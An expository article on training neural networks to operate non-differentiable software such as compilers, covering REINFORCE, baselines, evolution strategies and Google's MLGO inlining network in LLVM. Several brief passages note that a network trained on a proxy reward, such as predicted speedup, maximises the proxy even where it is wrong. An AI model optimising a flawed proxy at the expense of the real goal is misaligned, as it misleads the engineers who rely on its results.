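# Neural networks that learn to operate compilers, SLAM systems, solvers and other software, and the oversight problems this raises

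## Neural networks, software tools and the missing gradient

A neural network can learn to operate other software. Its outputs are commands, such as to merge two functions, send data faster, search a particular branch first or type a line into a terminal. The other program carries out the command and returns a result, and training changes the network so that later commands lead to better results. Researchers have built such networks to operate compilers, network protocols, robot mapping software and mathematical solvers. Language models now operate most kinds of software.

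All of these projects face the same difficulty. The standard way to train a neural network depends on calculating how a small change inside the network would change the final result. When the network's output must pass through ordinary software to produce that result, the calculation usually gives zero or is impossible.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results together with a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two neurons.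 The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and there may be millions, billions or even trillions of them, too many to set by hand. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) describes learning as a search for parameter values that make the whole function perform well.

The search needs a score. For a network that labels photographs, the score is a measure of error, the loss, averaged over examples whose correct labels people already know. The gradient is the list of numbers saying how the score changes when each parameter is nudged, with one number for each parameter. Gradient descent uses that list to take a small step downhill:

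new parameter = old parameter − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with that parameter)

It then repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time.

Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient. A toy network with two parameters and no nonlinear functions is enough to show it. Let the input be x = 2 and the correct output 4. The first neuron computes h = w₁x, the second computes y = w₂h, and the loss is (y − 4)². With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, h is 1, y is 3 and the loss is 1. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works towards the input:

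- The loss changes at the rate 2(y − 4) = −2 for each unit of y.
- Since y = w₂h, the loss changes at the rate −2 × h = −2 for each unit of w₂, and −2 × w₂ = −6 for each unit of h.
- Since h = w₁x, the loss changes at the rate −6 × x = −12 for each unit of w₁.

Raising either parameter therefore lowers the loss, and w₁ has six times the effect of w₂. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ becomes 0.62 and w₂ becomes 3.02. The output rises to about 3.74 and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.07.

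Strictly, "backpropagation" means only the backward calculation of gradients, though people often use the word for the whole training process. A separate optimiser, such as gradient descent, then uses the gradients to change the parameters. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) treats this distinction as essential. It also matters for software tools, because the backward calculation still works inside the network even where it fails in the software outside it.

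In the toy example, each number in the gradient is a product of rates, one for each step between the parameter and the loss. Every step must therefore be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its inputs at a computable rate. A single step with no usable rate makes the product unusable for every parameter before it.

### A compiler choice with no slope

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run and optimizes them for size or speed. Much of this work consists of discrete choices, such as whether to inline a function call. At each call site, the place where one function calls another, the compiler can keep the call or replace it with a copy of the called function's body. Copying saves the overhead of the call and may allow further optimizations, but it can also make the program larger and compilation slower. *Formal Performance and Compile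 Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics* (2026) models each call site as having exactly two options, "inline" and "preserve".

Compilers have traditionally made this choice with hand-written rules. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, estimates the cost of the copy and compares it with a threshold. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaces that rule with a neural network that outputs 1 for "inline" and 0 for "do not inline".

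Suppose such a network produces a number z for one call site, and the compiler inlines the call whenever z is zero or more. In this invented example, the calling function takes up 200 bytes and would grow to 230 with the called function copied into it. The called function takes up 50 bytes, and since nothing else calls it, the compiler can delete the original afterwards. Inlining then saves 200 − 230 + 50 = 20 bytes, and a program of 10,000 bytes shrinks to 9,980.

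A plot of the program's size against z is flat at 10,000 bytes for every negative z, drops at zero, and is flat at 9,980 from there on. Moving z from −3 to −2.9 changes nothing, because the compiler either inlines the function or doesn't. The slope is 0 everywhere except at the drop, where it is undefined. Backpropagation would multiply that 0 by the rate at which z changes with each parameter, so every number in the gradient would also be 0. Gradient descent would leave the network unchanged, even though inlining would save 20 bytes. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) derives the same result for any branch in a program that depends on a comparison, where the derivative exists almost everywhere but is "uninformative".

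One remedy is to smooth the jump. An S-shaped curve replaces the yes/no test, and the program returns a weighted average of its two branches. If the curve gives "inline" a weight of 0.3, the result is 0.3 × 9,980 + 0.7 × 10,000 = 9,994 bytes, which changes with small changes in z. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) applies this technique to simulations of many interacting individuals. It suits programs that researchers can rewrite and whose branches return numbers, which can be averaged.

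A compiler either inlines a function at a call site or leaves the call in place, and the two resulting programs cannot be combined into a weighted average. Mixing the branches would also require running both. Inlining one function changes how much inlining at later sites helps or hurts, so the choices cannot be smoothed one at a time. Even 20 call sites allow more than a million combinations. *Magellan* (2026) notes that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

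Another approach avoids slopes altogether by changing a parameter slightly, recompiling, and checking whether the program got smaller. In the example, most of these changes would have no effect. Blondel and Roulet also say that methods which only evaluate the score scale badly, and suggest limiting them to fewer than about ten parameters. That limit is too pessimistic as a general rule, since Trofin and colleagues also trained their inlining network with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trial and error without any gradient from the compiler. Still, recompiling separately for each parameter is impractical when there are millions of them.

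If the network inlines at this site with a probability of 0.3, the average size over many compilations is 9,994 bytes. That average changes smoothly with the probability, even though the size from any single compilation does not. The score-function estimator, the main way around the missing gradient, works with such averages and needs only sampled choices and their results.

In this arrangement the compiler is a black box, meaning that the training method can run it on chosen inputs but does not use its inner workings. The term applies even though LLVM's source code, including its inlining rules, is public.

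### Controller and interface

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, generalized the arrangement. They started from the Neural Turing Machine of 2014, a network with an external memory that its designers had made differentiable so that backpropagation could pass through it. Many useful things outside a network are not differentiable. A search engine, for example, takes a query and returns a page of results, but no gradient.

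They therefore divided the system into a controller and its interfaces. The controller is the neural network, "the only part of the system which learns", and it operates each interface through a fixed set of commands. Their list of possible interfaces included a memory, a database, a search engine and "a piece of software such as a theorem verifier", a program that checks mathematical proofs. In 2015 most of these were still future possibilities, and their own experiments used only simple tapes of symbols.

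Their case for discrete interfaces was partly about computation. Every read from a differentiable memory has to involve all of its cells a little, so the computation per read grows with the size of the memory. A differentiable search engine built the same way would have to blend every page in its index for each query. A discrete interface returns one thing, often with an amount of computation that doesn't depend on how much it holds. So giving up the gradient can save computation, at least for large tools.

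Zaremba and Sutskever used the word "interface" for software outside the network that takes a command and returns a result, which later work mostly calls a "tool". A good deal of this research has focused on compilers and three other kinds of tool.

- A network protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange data, including, in some protocols, how fast each sender may transmit over a shared link.
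- A SLAM system (the letters stand for simultaneous localisation and mapping) builds a map from a robot's sensor readings while working out where on that map the robot is.
- A solver takes a problem in the form of formulas or constraints and searches for values that satisfy them, or for a proof that there are none.

### Actions, rewards and trial and error

The terms for training a controller come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. An action is a single choice that the network passes to a tool. The policy is the network viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and tool responses from the start of a task to its end. The reward is the number that training uses to score a trajectory.

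For inlining, one trajectory might be the compilation of a file with three call sites. Suppose the policy inlines the first call (to which it gave a probability of 0.3), preserves the second (0.6) and inlines the third (0.5). The probability of the whole sequence is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09.

Trofin and colleagues define the reward for each action as the number of bytes it saves. The first action saves 20, as in the earlier example, and preserving a call always scores 0. At the third site, the calling function again grows from 200 to 230 bytes, but the compiler cannot delete the called function because other functions still need it, so the action scores −30. The trajectory's total reward is −10.

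Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to raise the expected reward, which is the average over all possible trajectories, each counted in proportion to its probability. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, τ for a trajectory and R for its total reward:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

The sum includes every trajectory the policy could produce. There are usually far too many to list, so training runs the tool on a sample of them.

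Trofin and colleagues could not use ordinary supervised learning, which trains a network on examples with correct labels, because nobody knows whether inlining at a given call site is the best choice. Reinforcement learning doesn't require correct labels, only that the tool can be run and the outcome measured. The drawback is that training improves whatever the reward measures, here a count of bytes, without accounting for anything else.

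The blindness does little harm here because Trofin and colleagues replaced only the rule that chooses where to inline. They kept the existing code that performs the inlining, and that code preserves the program's meaning. A poor policy can therefore waste space, but none of its choices can change what the compiled program computes.

### Predicting a tool, calling it, and learning to call it

The phrase "AI that uses software" covers several arrangements, and in some of them no network learns to use a tool. For example, a network may only predict what a tool would output. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever had a network read the text of short programs and predict what they would print. The network doesn't run the programs, so its predictions can differ from their actual output.

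A programmer may write code that calls a tool at fixed points. For example, a question-answering service might send every question to a search engine and paste the results into a language model's input. The programmer has decided when the search happens, and the network receives the results whether or not they help.

Other networks learn when and how to call a tool. Lambert's 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes how this works in language models. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A separate program, the orchestrator, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model then continues writing. Training teaches the model when to make a request, how to format it and what to do with the result.

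A language model normally learns by predicting text, and during that training the tool's output sits in the same stream of text as the model's own words. Developers exclude this output from the loss so that the model learns to use the tool without learning to imitate it. Lambert also shows that in Kimi K3, a language model from July 2026, the average number of steps per task rose along with the scores as reinforcement learning continued. He describes the depth of the model's tool use as "learned, not prompted". Only a network of this kind has a policy for its tool, and only its training has to overcome the missing gradient.

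The inlining network has only two actions, and its worst mistake is a bloated program. A language model with a terminal can request almost anything a computer does. Its actions have what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls "direct effects" on the systems it connects to. An open-ended goal doesn't specify which steps the model should take or when the work is finished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, autonomous action makes it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm, so the safety question is whether people can still see what such a system is doing, judge it and stop it in time.

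## Learning from sampled actions

The score-function estimator trains a network through the average result of many sampled actions, which changes smoothly even where a single result jumps. It estimates the gradient of the expected reward from the sampled actions, the probabilities the network gave them and the rewards that followed. Several fields developed the estimator separately and gave it different names. Some authors call it the likelihood ratio method, and machine-learning researchers often call it REINFORCE, after a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams.

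### Deriving the estimator

Take a policy that makes a single choice. It picks action a with probability p_θ(a), and the tool's result earns a reward R(a). The expected reward is a sum over every available action:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(a) R(a)

Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J. The reward for a given action doesn't depend on the network's parameters, because inlining a particular call saves 20 bytes whatever probability the network gave it. Only the probabilities change, so

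∇J = Σ R(a) ∇p_θ(a)

No derivative of the tool appears here, but the sum still covers every action. For a file with 20 call sites, that would mean more than a million compilations. An average over a few sampled actions would be much cheaper. To become such an average, each term needs the factor p_θ(a), which is how often the action turns up in sampling. The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies it:

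∇log p_θ(a) = ∇p_θ(a) / p_θ(a), and therefore ∇p_θ(a) = p_θ(a) ∇log p_θ(a)

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ p_θ(a) R(a) ∇log p_θ(a)

This is the average value of R(a) ∇log p_θ(a) when the policy itself picks the actions. With N sampled actions, the estimate is

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ R(aₙ) ∇log p_θ(aₙ)

The factor ∇log p_θ(a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the sampled action more likely. Backpropagation can compute it because it involves only the network. The reward is just a number, so training doesn't require the tool's derivative. The tool can therefore be a compiler, a search engine or anything else that someone can run and score.

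Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to increase the expected reward. This makes an action with a large positive reward more likely and one with a negative reward less likely.

According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), the formula is valid only if the probability of each action is a continuous function of the parameters, though the reward may jump from one action to the next. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that breaks this condition. If x is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, its average is θ/2, which rises at a rate of ½ as θ grows, but the formula gives −½. It fails because θ determines which values x can take. A network that chooses from a fixed list of actions avoids this problem because it normally gives every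 action a probability above zero.

### Noise and baselines

The estimate is right on average, but an estimate from a single sample can be far off. Suppose a policy makes one yes/no choice, with a reward of 10 for "yes" and 6 for "no". The network outputs a number z, called a logit, and an S-shaped function turns it into the probability p of "yes". At z = 0 the two choices are equally likely.

The expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. At this point p rises at a rate of 0.25 for each unit of z, so the true gradient is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". A single sample therefore gives one of two estimates:

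- "Yes" gives 10 × 0.5 = 5.
- "No" gives 6 × (−0.5) = −3.

Their mean is 1, as it should be, but their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 16. Half the time the update goes the wrong way, because sampling "no" earns a positive reward and so makes "no" more likely. Learning works only because the update is larger when "yes" is sampled. Averaging 100 samples would cut the variance to 0.16 but would require running the tool 100 times.

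A remedy that takes less computation is to subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 8, "yes" gives (10 − 8) × 0.5 = 1 and "no" gives (6 − 8) × (−0.5) = 1. Both estimates equal the true gradient, so the variance is 0.

Subtracting a constant b does not bias the estimate. It changes the average by b × Σ p_θ(a) ∇log p_θ(a), which equals b × Σ ∇p_θ(a). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

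In practice, baselines rarely remove all the noise. If "yes" already has a probability of 0.9, the expected reward is 9.6, and using that as the baseline lowers the variance from about 3.7 to 0.9. The best baseline here would be 6.4, according to a formula that Schulman and colleagues give for a single parameter. The formula weights each action's reward by the square of the gradient of that action's log-probability, so the rarer action counts for more. Most researchers use an estimate of the expected reward instead, often from a second network trained to predict it. Some language-model training uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem.

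### Crediting a sequence of actions

Operating most tools takes many commands in a row. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the tool's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the tool's responses don't contain the network's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. Training therefore needs no mathematical model of the tool, even if the tool is unpredictable, such as a busy network link.

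An action can't affect rewards that came before it. Those earlier rewards are already fixed when the policy chooses, so they act like a constant baseline and contribute nothing on average. Leaving them out reduces the noise:

∇J = average over trajectories of Σₜ ∇log p_θ(aₜ | hₜ) × (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T)

Here hₜ is everything the policy has seen up to step t, and rₜ is the reward at that step.

In the file with three call sites, the rewards were 20, 0 and −30. Crediting every action with the total would multiply each log-probability gradient by −10. Counting only the rewards from each action onward gives multipliers of −10, −30 and −30. The third action is no longer credited with the 20 bytes saved at the first site. The second action, which preserved a call and earned a reward of 0, is still penalized for the third action's result.

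The *credit assignment problem* is working out which actions deserve the credit or blame. The estimator solves it only by averaging. Suppose the second choice has no effect on the third, which is to inline half the time. The second choice then scores −30 on half the runs and 0 on the rest. Subtracting a baseline of −15 turns these scores into −15 and +15, which cancel out over many compilations.

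Salimans, Ho and colleagues show in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the gradient estimator's variance grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in a trajectory when single actions have little correlation with the final result. A common fix is to discount later rewards, so that they count for less. This reduces the variance but biases the gradient when an early action has lasting effects.

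Programmers don't have to derive a new formula for each system. Schulman and colleagues represent a computation as a *stochastic computation graph*, a diagram that separates fixed calculations from random samples. Ordinary backpropagation runs through the fixed calculations. Where a random sample blocks backpropagation, their method adds the gradient of that sample's log-probability, multiplied by the costs that come after the sample. This works even if the computation after the sample is discontinuous or unknown.

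To implement this, programmers write a substitute loss that multiplies each action's log-probability by the costs that follow it, then sums the products. The program treats the costs as constants, and standard software computes the gradient.

### When the reward never turns up

The estimator can only reinforce actions that the policy has tried. Suppose a task requires ten choices with five options each, and the reward is 1 only if all ten are correct. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences, so a policy that picks at random will succeed once in that many tries on average, which would take 113 days at one try per second. Every failed try has a reward of 0 and gives a gradient estimate of 0, so the policy doesn't change until its first success.

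This is the problem of *exploration*, or finding good actions that the policy doesn't yet favour. Baselines don't solve it, because when every reward is zero, there is no information about which action was better.

A curriculum starts with easier versions of the task. With two choices, a random policy succeeds once in 25 tries. Once the policy has learned those two, a third choice adds only five options to search. A warm start instead begins reinforcement learning from a network that already imitates reasonable behaviour. If that network gets each choice right 80% of the time, it gets all ten right about once in nine tries. Even quite poor imitation can lead to some reward where a random policy would get none.

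### The tape experiments of 2015

Zaremba and Sutskever tested the estimator on the RL-NTM, their version of the Neural Turing Machine with discrete interfaces. The controller worked with three tapes:

- The input tape held the symbols to process. Its reading head could move left, move right or stay.
- The memory tape stored lists of real numbers, and its head could move in the same ways.
- The output tape accepted symbols but could not be read. Its head could only stay or move forward.

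REINFORCE trained the head movements, which decided where the controller read and wrote, while backpropagation trained what it wrote to memory and which symbol it predicted. Both methods aimed to raise the log-probability of the correct output symbols. The controller received a learning signal only when it chose to make a prediction, so the training procedure capped the number of steps and forced the controller to predict when few steps remained.

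The main controller was an LSTM, a kind of network that carries information from one step to the next. A second, "direct access" controller added built-in routes for copying an input symbol straight to the memory or the output. All five tasks involved rearranging symbols from a set of 30.

| Task | Required output | LSTM | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The input unchanged | Solved | Solved |
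| DuplicatedInput | One copy of each symbol, from an input that repeats each three times | Solved | Solved |
| Reverse | The input backwards | Failed | Solved |
| RepeatCopy | The input two or three times over, as its first symbol specifies | Failed | Solved |
| ForwardReverse | The input backwards, without moving the input head back | Failed | Solved |

ForwardReverse is the most interesting of these tasks because the controller must store the whole sequence in memory before it writes anything. The direct-access controller learned to do this. But its copying routes suit exactly this kind of task, and Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged that the change would not help with many others.

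No task could be learned without a curriculum, except on sequences of about five symbols. Training moved to longer sequences whenever the error fell below a threshold, but always included some of the hardest examples. The curriculum was much less effective without them. Each task was either learned within 20,000 parameter updates or never learned. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same all-or-nothing pattern on a different problem.

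Adding long numbers was too difficult for the controller, as was RepeatCopy when the input head could only move forward. The controller reached a reasonable score on sorting, but with an ad hoc method that relied heavily on its internal memory.

The noise also made programming errors hard to find. Checking the gradient by sampling would have taken billions of samples even on a tiny problem. Zaremba and Sutskever instead listed every possible action sequence for a small task, weighted each by its probability and computed the exact answer. The check showed that their early implementations were wrong.

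The experiments showed that REINFORCE can train a controller to operate a discrete tool. They are weaker evidence about real software, because a tape responds instantly and its commands are very simple.

### Better interfaces and better teachers

Later work solved some of the tasks that had failed. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) switched to Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each action. The standard version never learned to reverse a sequence. After three changes to how it estimated rewards, the method learned to add two 100-digit numbers in all ten training runs. The resulting controllers could also add 1,000-digit numbers. Multiplication by a single digit worked on 100-digit numbers but failed on 1,000-digit ones.

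Larger controllers often did worse. Even when Zaremba and colleagues supplied the correct actions, large recurrent networks learned to turn round after about ten symbols, the length of the longest training sequence, instead of at the end marker. A simple network without memory reversed sequences of every length tested. Finding good actions was therefore not the only obstacle.

Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, redesigned a neural controller's interface so that it could sort lists much longer than those it trained on. A controller that received every pair of elements at once could sort lists of 10 to 20 items, the sizes used in training, but failed completely on lists of 40. They then gave the controller four movable pointers, and it received only comparisons between the items at and next to those pointers. Trained on the same sizes,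 it sorted every test list, including lists of 1,000 items.

Adding commands for calling functions made faster algorithms possible. Reinforcement learning combined with imitation of quicksort, a standard fast sorting algorithm, then produced a controller that sorted 1,000 items in about 25,600 steps, compared with quicksort's 27,600. Without quicksort to imitate, the controller still sorted every list correctly, but it settled on a slow algorithm that needed about 502,000 steps.

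That run from scratch had also needed an extra reward for each swap that brought the list closer to sorted order. Such rewards helped the network learn to sort correctly sooner but made it easier for it to get stuck on an inefficient method. The step counts overstate the network's efficiency, because on an ordinary processor each of its decisions can take longer than the simple operation it chooses.

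A controller can also need less labelled data if it uses tools that already work. In *Sequential Coordination of Deep Models for Learning Visual Arithmetic*, Crawford, Rabusseau and Pineau (2018) gave a controller access to trained image classifiers and basic arithmetic operations. It learned to do arithmetic on handwritten digits from far fewer labelled images than an ordinary image network needed, though it still trained on those images many thousands of times.

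### Other ways round the missing gradient

The score-function estimator requires very little of the tool, but its gradient estimates are noisy as a result. The alternatives need more access to the tool, more computation or more preparation.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | Sampled actions, their probabilities and rewards | Noisy estimates, so many runs of the tool |
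| Pathwise derivative | A continuous result with a computable derivative | Fails when the result jumps |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of each run | A full run for each altered copy of the network |
| Learned imitation of the tool | Examples of the tool's inputs and outputs | A second network, whose errors can mislead the first |
| Differentiable rebuild | A new version of the tool made of smooth operations | Programming effort, extra computation and possible loss of accuracy |

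**Pathwise derivatives** are computed by differentiating through the tool itself. They suit continuous actions, such as a speed, which the policy can produce by adding random noise to an output μ. Suppose the noise z follows a standard normal distribution, the action is x = μ + z and the reward is x². At μ = 1, the true gradient of the expected reward is 2. The pathwise estimate, 2x, has a variance of 4, while the score-function estimate, x²z, has a variance of 30, so the score-function method would need 7.5 times as many samples for the same precision.

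Schulman and colleagues point out, however, that pathwise estimates become very noisy when the reward is a rough function of the action. They are also valid only if the final result is continuous in the parameters, a condition that a compiler's inlining threshold breaks.

**Evolution strategies** add the noise to the network's parameters instead of its actions. Let F be the total reward, ε a list of random numbers with one for each parameter, and σ the size of the disturbance. Then

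∇ E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

where E means the average over random draws of ε. In practice, training creates n altered copies of the network, runs each one and combines the results:

new θ = θ + α × (1/(nσ)) Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size. This is the score-function estimator again, with the random choice moved from the actions to the parameters. It doesn't need backpropagation, and its noise doesn't grow in the same way with the length of the task.

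Salimans and colleagues found evolution strategies easy to spread over many machines, because each worker only has to share its reward. With 1,440 parallel workers, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games, the method needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match the final performance of a leading reinforcement-learning method, which matters when each run means compiling a large program.

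Every copy changes all the parameters at once, so the method doesn't need as many runs as parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with billions of parameters using only 30 copies per step. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, one three-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best result from two standard reinforcement-learning methods was 32.5%.

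Later work casts doubt on that lead. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeats the comparison with GRPO, one of the same two methods, and finds evolution strategies within 3 to 4 percentage points of it. The paper suggests that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarizes evidence that smaller models also lose more of their earlier abilities under evolution strategies, possibly because the updates are larger and change more parameters.

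The computation required, at least, has fallen sharply. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models by giving the random changes a simpler structure. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) shows that for large networks, even the simplest structure keeps nearly all the sampling efficiency. It also uses the other copies' rewards as a baseline, which halves the number of runs for each random direction.

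**A learned imitation** is a second network that predicts the tool's output and takes its place during training. Gradients can pass through the imitation, and the real tool returns after training. Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019), in *Neural network gradient-based learning of black-box function interfaces*, tested this on questions about tables, such as which countries won more than seven gold medals. When they trained the imitation first and then froze it, the system answered only 17% of questions correctly, because the imitation had learned from inputs unlike those the main network later sent it. Continuing to train the imitation alongside the main network raised accuracy to 98%.

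An imperfect imitation can still be useful. In one task, the system had to read four handwritten digits and look up the result in a table. The imitation of the table was right only 70% of the time, but the system reached 95% accuracy when it used the real table.

Jacovi and colleagues also report that their method learned a digit-addition task much faster than reinforcement learning did. But they measured speed in parameter updates, and the reinforcement-learning system used a step size a hundred times smaller, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. All their tasks needed just one call to the tool, and they left longer sequences of calls to future work.

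**A differentiable rebuild** is a version of the tool rewritten so that backpropagation can pass through it. Jacovi and colleagues note that building one may be difficult and can sacrifice the accuracy of the original. It also takes extra computation, and Li and colleagues point out that differentiable commands tend to generalize less well than discrete ones. The approach is most practical where much of the tool is already smooth arithmetic, as in parts of a SLAM system. For some solvers, researchers have found ways to construct a useful gradient without changing the solver.

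## Compilers that consult a trained network

Compilers suit trial-and-error training. Many copies can run in parallel, and the size of a compiled program can be measured without random noise. Trofin and colleagues chose inlining to reduce program size as their pilot problem partly for that reason. As far as they knew, theirs was the first full integration of machine learning into a complex part of an industrial compiler.

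### Two choices with no answer key

Inlining decisions depend on each other. In an invented example, a function foo calls bar, which calls baz. The three take up 100, 40 and 30 bytes. Other code also needs baz, so the compiler can't delete it. LLVM works upwards from the bottom of the call graph, the map of which functions call which, so it first decides whether to copy baz into bar.

| Copy baz into bar | Copy bar into foo | Bytes saved |
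|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | −20 |
| No | Yes | 15 |
| Yes | Yes | 50 |

The first copy makes bar 20 bytes larger. But suppose foo always passes the number 3 to bar. Once all the code is inside foo, the compiler can work out the answer in advance and delete most of what it copied. Foo then shrinks to 90 bytes, and the compiler can delete bar, which is now 60 bytes. The best result therefore depends on a first copy that seems like a mistake when judged by its immediate effect.

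An engineer can try all four combinations of decisions for two call sites. A real program has thousands of call sites and too many combinations to try, so nobody can supply the correct decisions as labels.

The order of optimizations raises the same difficulty. A compiler improves a program in steps called passes, most of which work on an intermediate representation (IR), an internal language between source code and machine code. For example, a program might have three instructions: x = 4, y = x × 2, return y. One pass replaces calculations on known values with their results, and another deletes instructions whose results nothing uses. In that order, the first pass produces "return 8" and the second deletes the two assignments, leaving one instruction. In the opposite order, the deleting pass removes nothing because both assigned values are still used, and the program keeps all three instructions.

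*AutoPhase* (Haj-Ali, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out that choosing a good order for compiler passes is NP-hard. With 124 passes, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten. Compilers therefore come with fixed recipes, such as LLVM's -Oz, which aims to make programs small, and -O3, which aims to make them fast. But no single sequence is best for every program and processor, according to *MileStone* (Sadr and Alidoost Nia, 2026).

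### How MLGO learned to inline

At each call site, LLVM first handles any explicit instruction from the programmer and any case where inlining would be incorrect. If a choice remains, it computes 11 numbers and passes them to the network, which decides whether to inline the call.

| Subject | Numbers the network receives |
|---|---|
| Calling function | Basic blocks (runs of instructions without branches), blocks that execute only under some condition, users of the function |
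| Called function | The same three numbers |
| Call site | Height in the call graph, estimated cost of the copy, number of constant arguments |
| Whole call graph | Number of functions, number of calls between them |

These numbers leave out most of the call graph. Trofin and colleagues thought processing the whole graph at every call site might take too much computation, and the old heuristic had used roughly the same limited information.

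The reward was harder to set up. In principle, the reward for each action is the number of bytes it saves, but LLVM can't measure that during inlining because it generates machine code only later, and further inlining may change the same function again. Trofin and colleagues therefore compiled each module (roughly, the code from one source file) with and without inlining and used the difference in total size as the reward for every decision in the module. In the example above, both copies would get credit for the 50 bytes. In a module with hundreds of call sites, though, a good decision is also penalized for many bad ones. Trofin and colleagues acknowledged that this approach requires more data and may produce a worse policy.

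The baseline was the saving that LLVM's existing heuristic achieved on the same module. If the heuristic saves 400 bytes and the network saves 430, training multiplies the gradients by +30. If the network saves only 380, the multiplier is −20. So training reinforces the network's choices only when they save more than the heuristic it is meant to replace. The more usual baseline is a second network that predicts future savings, but the 11 numbers contain too little information to predict them.

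As a warm start, the network learned to imitate LLVM's heuristic by supervised learning, since LLVM can supply any number of examples of the heuristic's decisions. It then trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a refinement of REINFORCE.

The training set was an internal Google search application with over 28,000 modules. After about 12 hours of PPO training with 100 compilations running in parallel, a small network with two hidden layers made that application 4.95% smaller than -Oz did. Training a network of the same shape with evolution strategies took over 20 times the computation and saved 3.74%. A deeper network, trained with evolution strategies for even longer, saved 5.94%. Trofin and colleagues didn't train the deeper network with PPO, so the experiment shows which method takes less computation but not which could eventually produce the better policy.

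The largest size reduction was 7%. The networks also shrank programs they hadn't trained on, including the Clang compiler, and still did so four months later, after both LLVM and the programs had changed. Using a network added about 1% to compilation time.

Google then put the inlining network into production. In 2022, Trofin and colleagues reported that it made C++ code in Fuchsia, a Google operating system, 6.3% smaller. They had also trained a network for register allocation. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so when they are full the compiler must choose which value to move out. Training rewarded code with fewer extra transfers to and from memory. Large datacentre applications compiled with this network handled 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation lists inlining and register allocation as the two heuristics with learned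 replacements. A 2025 talk on *Magellan* named Chrome on phones and Google's Android search app among the users of the inlining network.

Speed is harder to use as a reward than code size because benchmark runs are slow and noisy. *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, a panel discussion by Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, includes a workaround from Huawei, whose engineers trained a model on more than 300,000 inlining configurations to predict how much faster a function would run. They then used the predictions as the reward for an inlining network, which could train for over a million iterations in a few days. However, such a network learns to maximize the predicted speedup, even where the prediction is wrong.

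### Correctness kept apart from policy

MLGO's main safety rule is "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". The network decides whether to inline, and LLVM's existing code does the inlining. Trofin and colleagues credit a 2006 thesis by Mark Stephenson with the idea of separating correctness from policy.

Under this rule, even a policy that returned "inline" for every call site would produce correct programs, but they would be large, and later passes would take longer and longer to process them. To prevent that, LLVM sets a hard limit on how much the number of instructions in a compilation unit may grow.

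Training also stops before release. Engineers remove the randomness that the policy needed for exploration, retest the policy and build it into LLVM as fixed code, so it can't change while people are using it. The same source code then always produces the same program, which developers rely on when they recompile only the parts of a project that have changed.

Trofin and colleagues accepted a policy that people can't understand because they expected it to outperform hand-written heuristics, which can consider only so many properties of a program before they become too hard to maintain. If the network handles a program badly, engineers can add that program to the training set or give the network another input. In an emergency, they can go back to the old heuristic for the affected module. In 2021 the team had little experience with such repairs. The lack of transparency matters less here than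 in most systems, because the worst likely outcome is an oversized or slow program, and engineers can measure size and speed.

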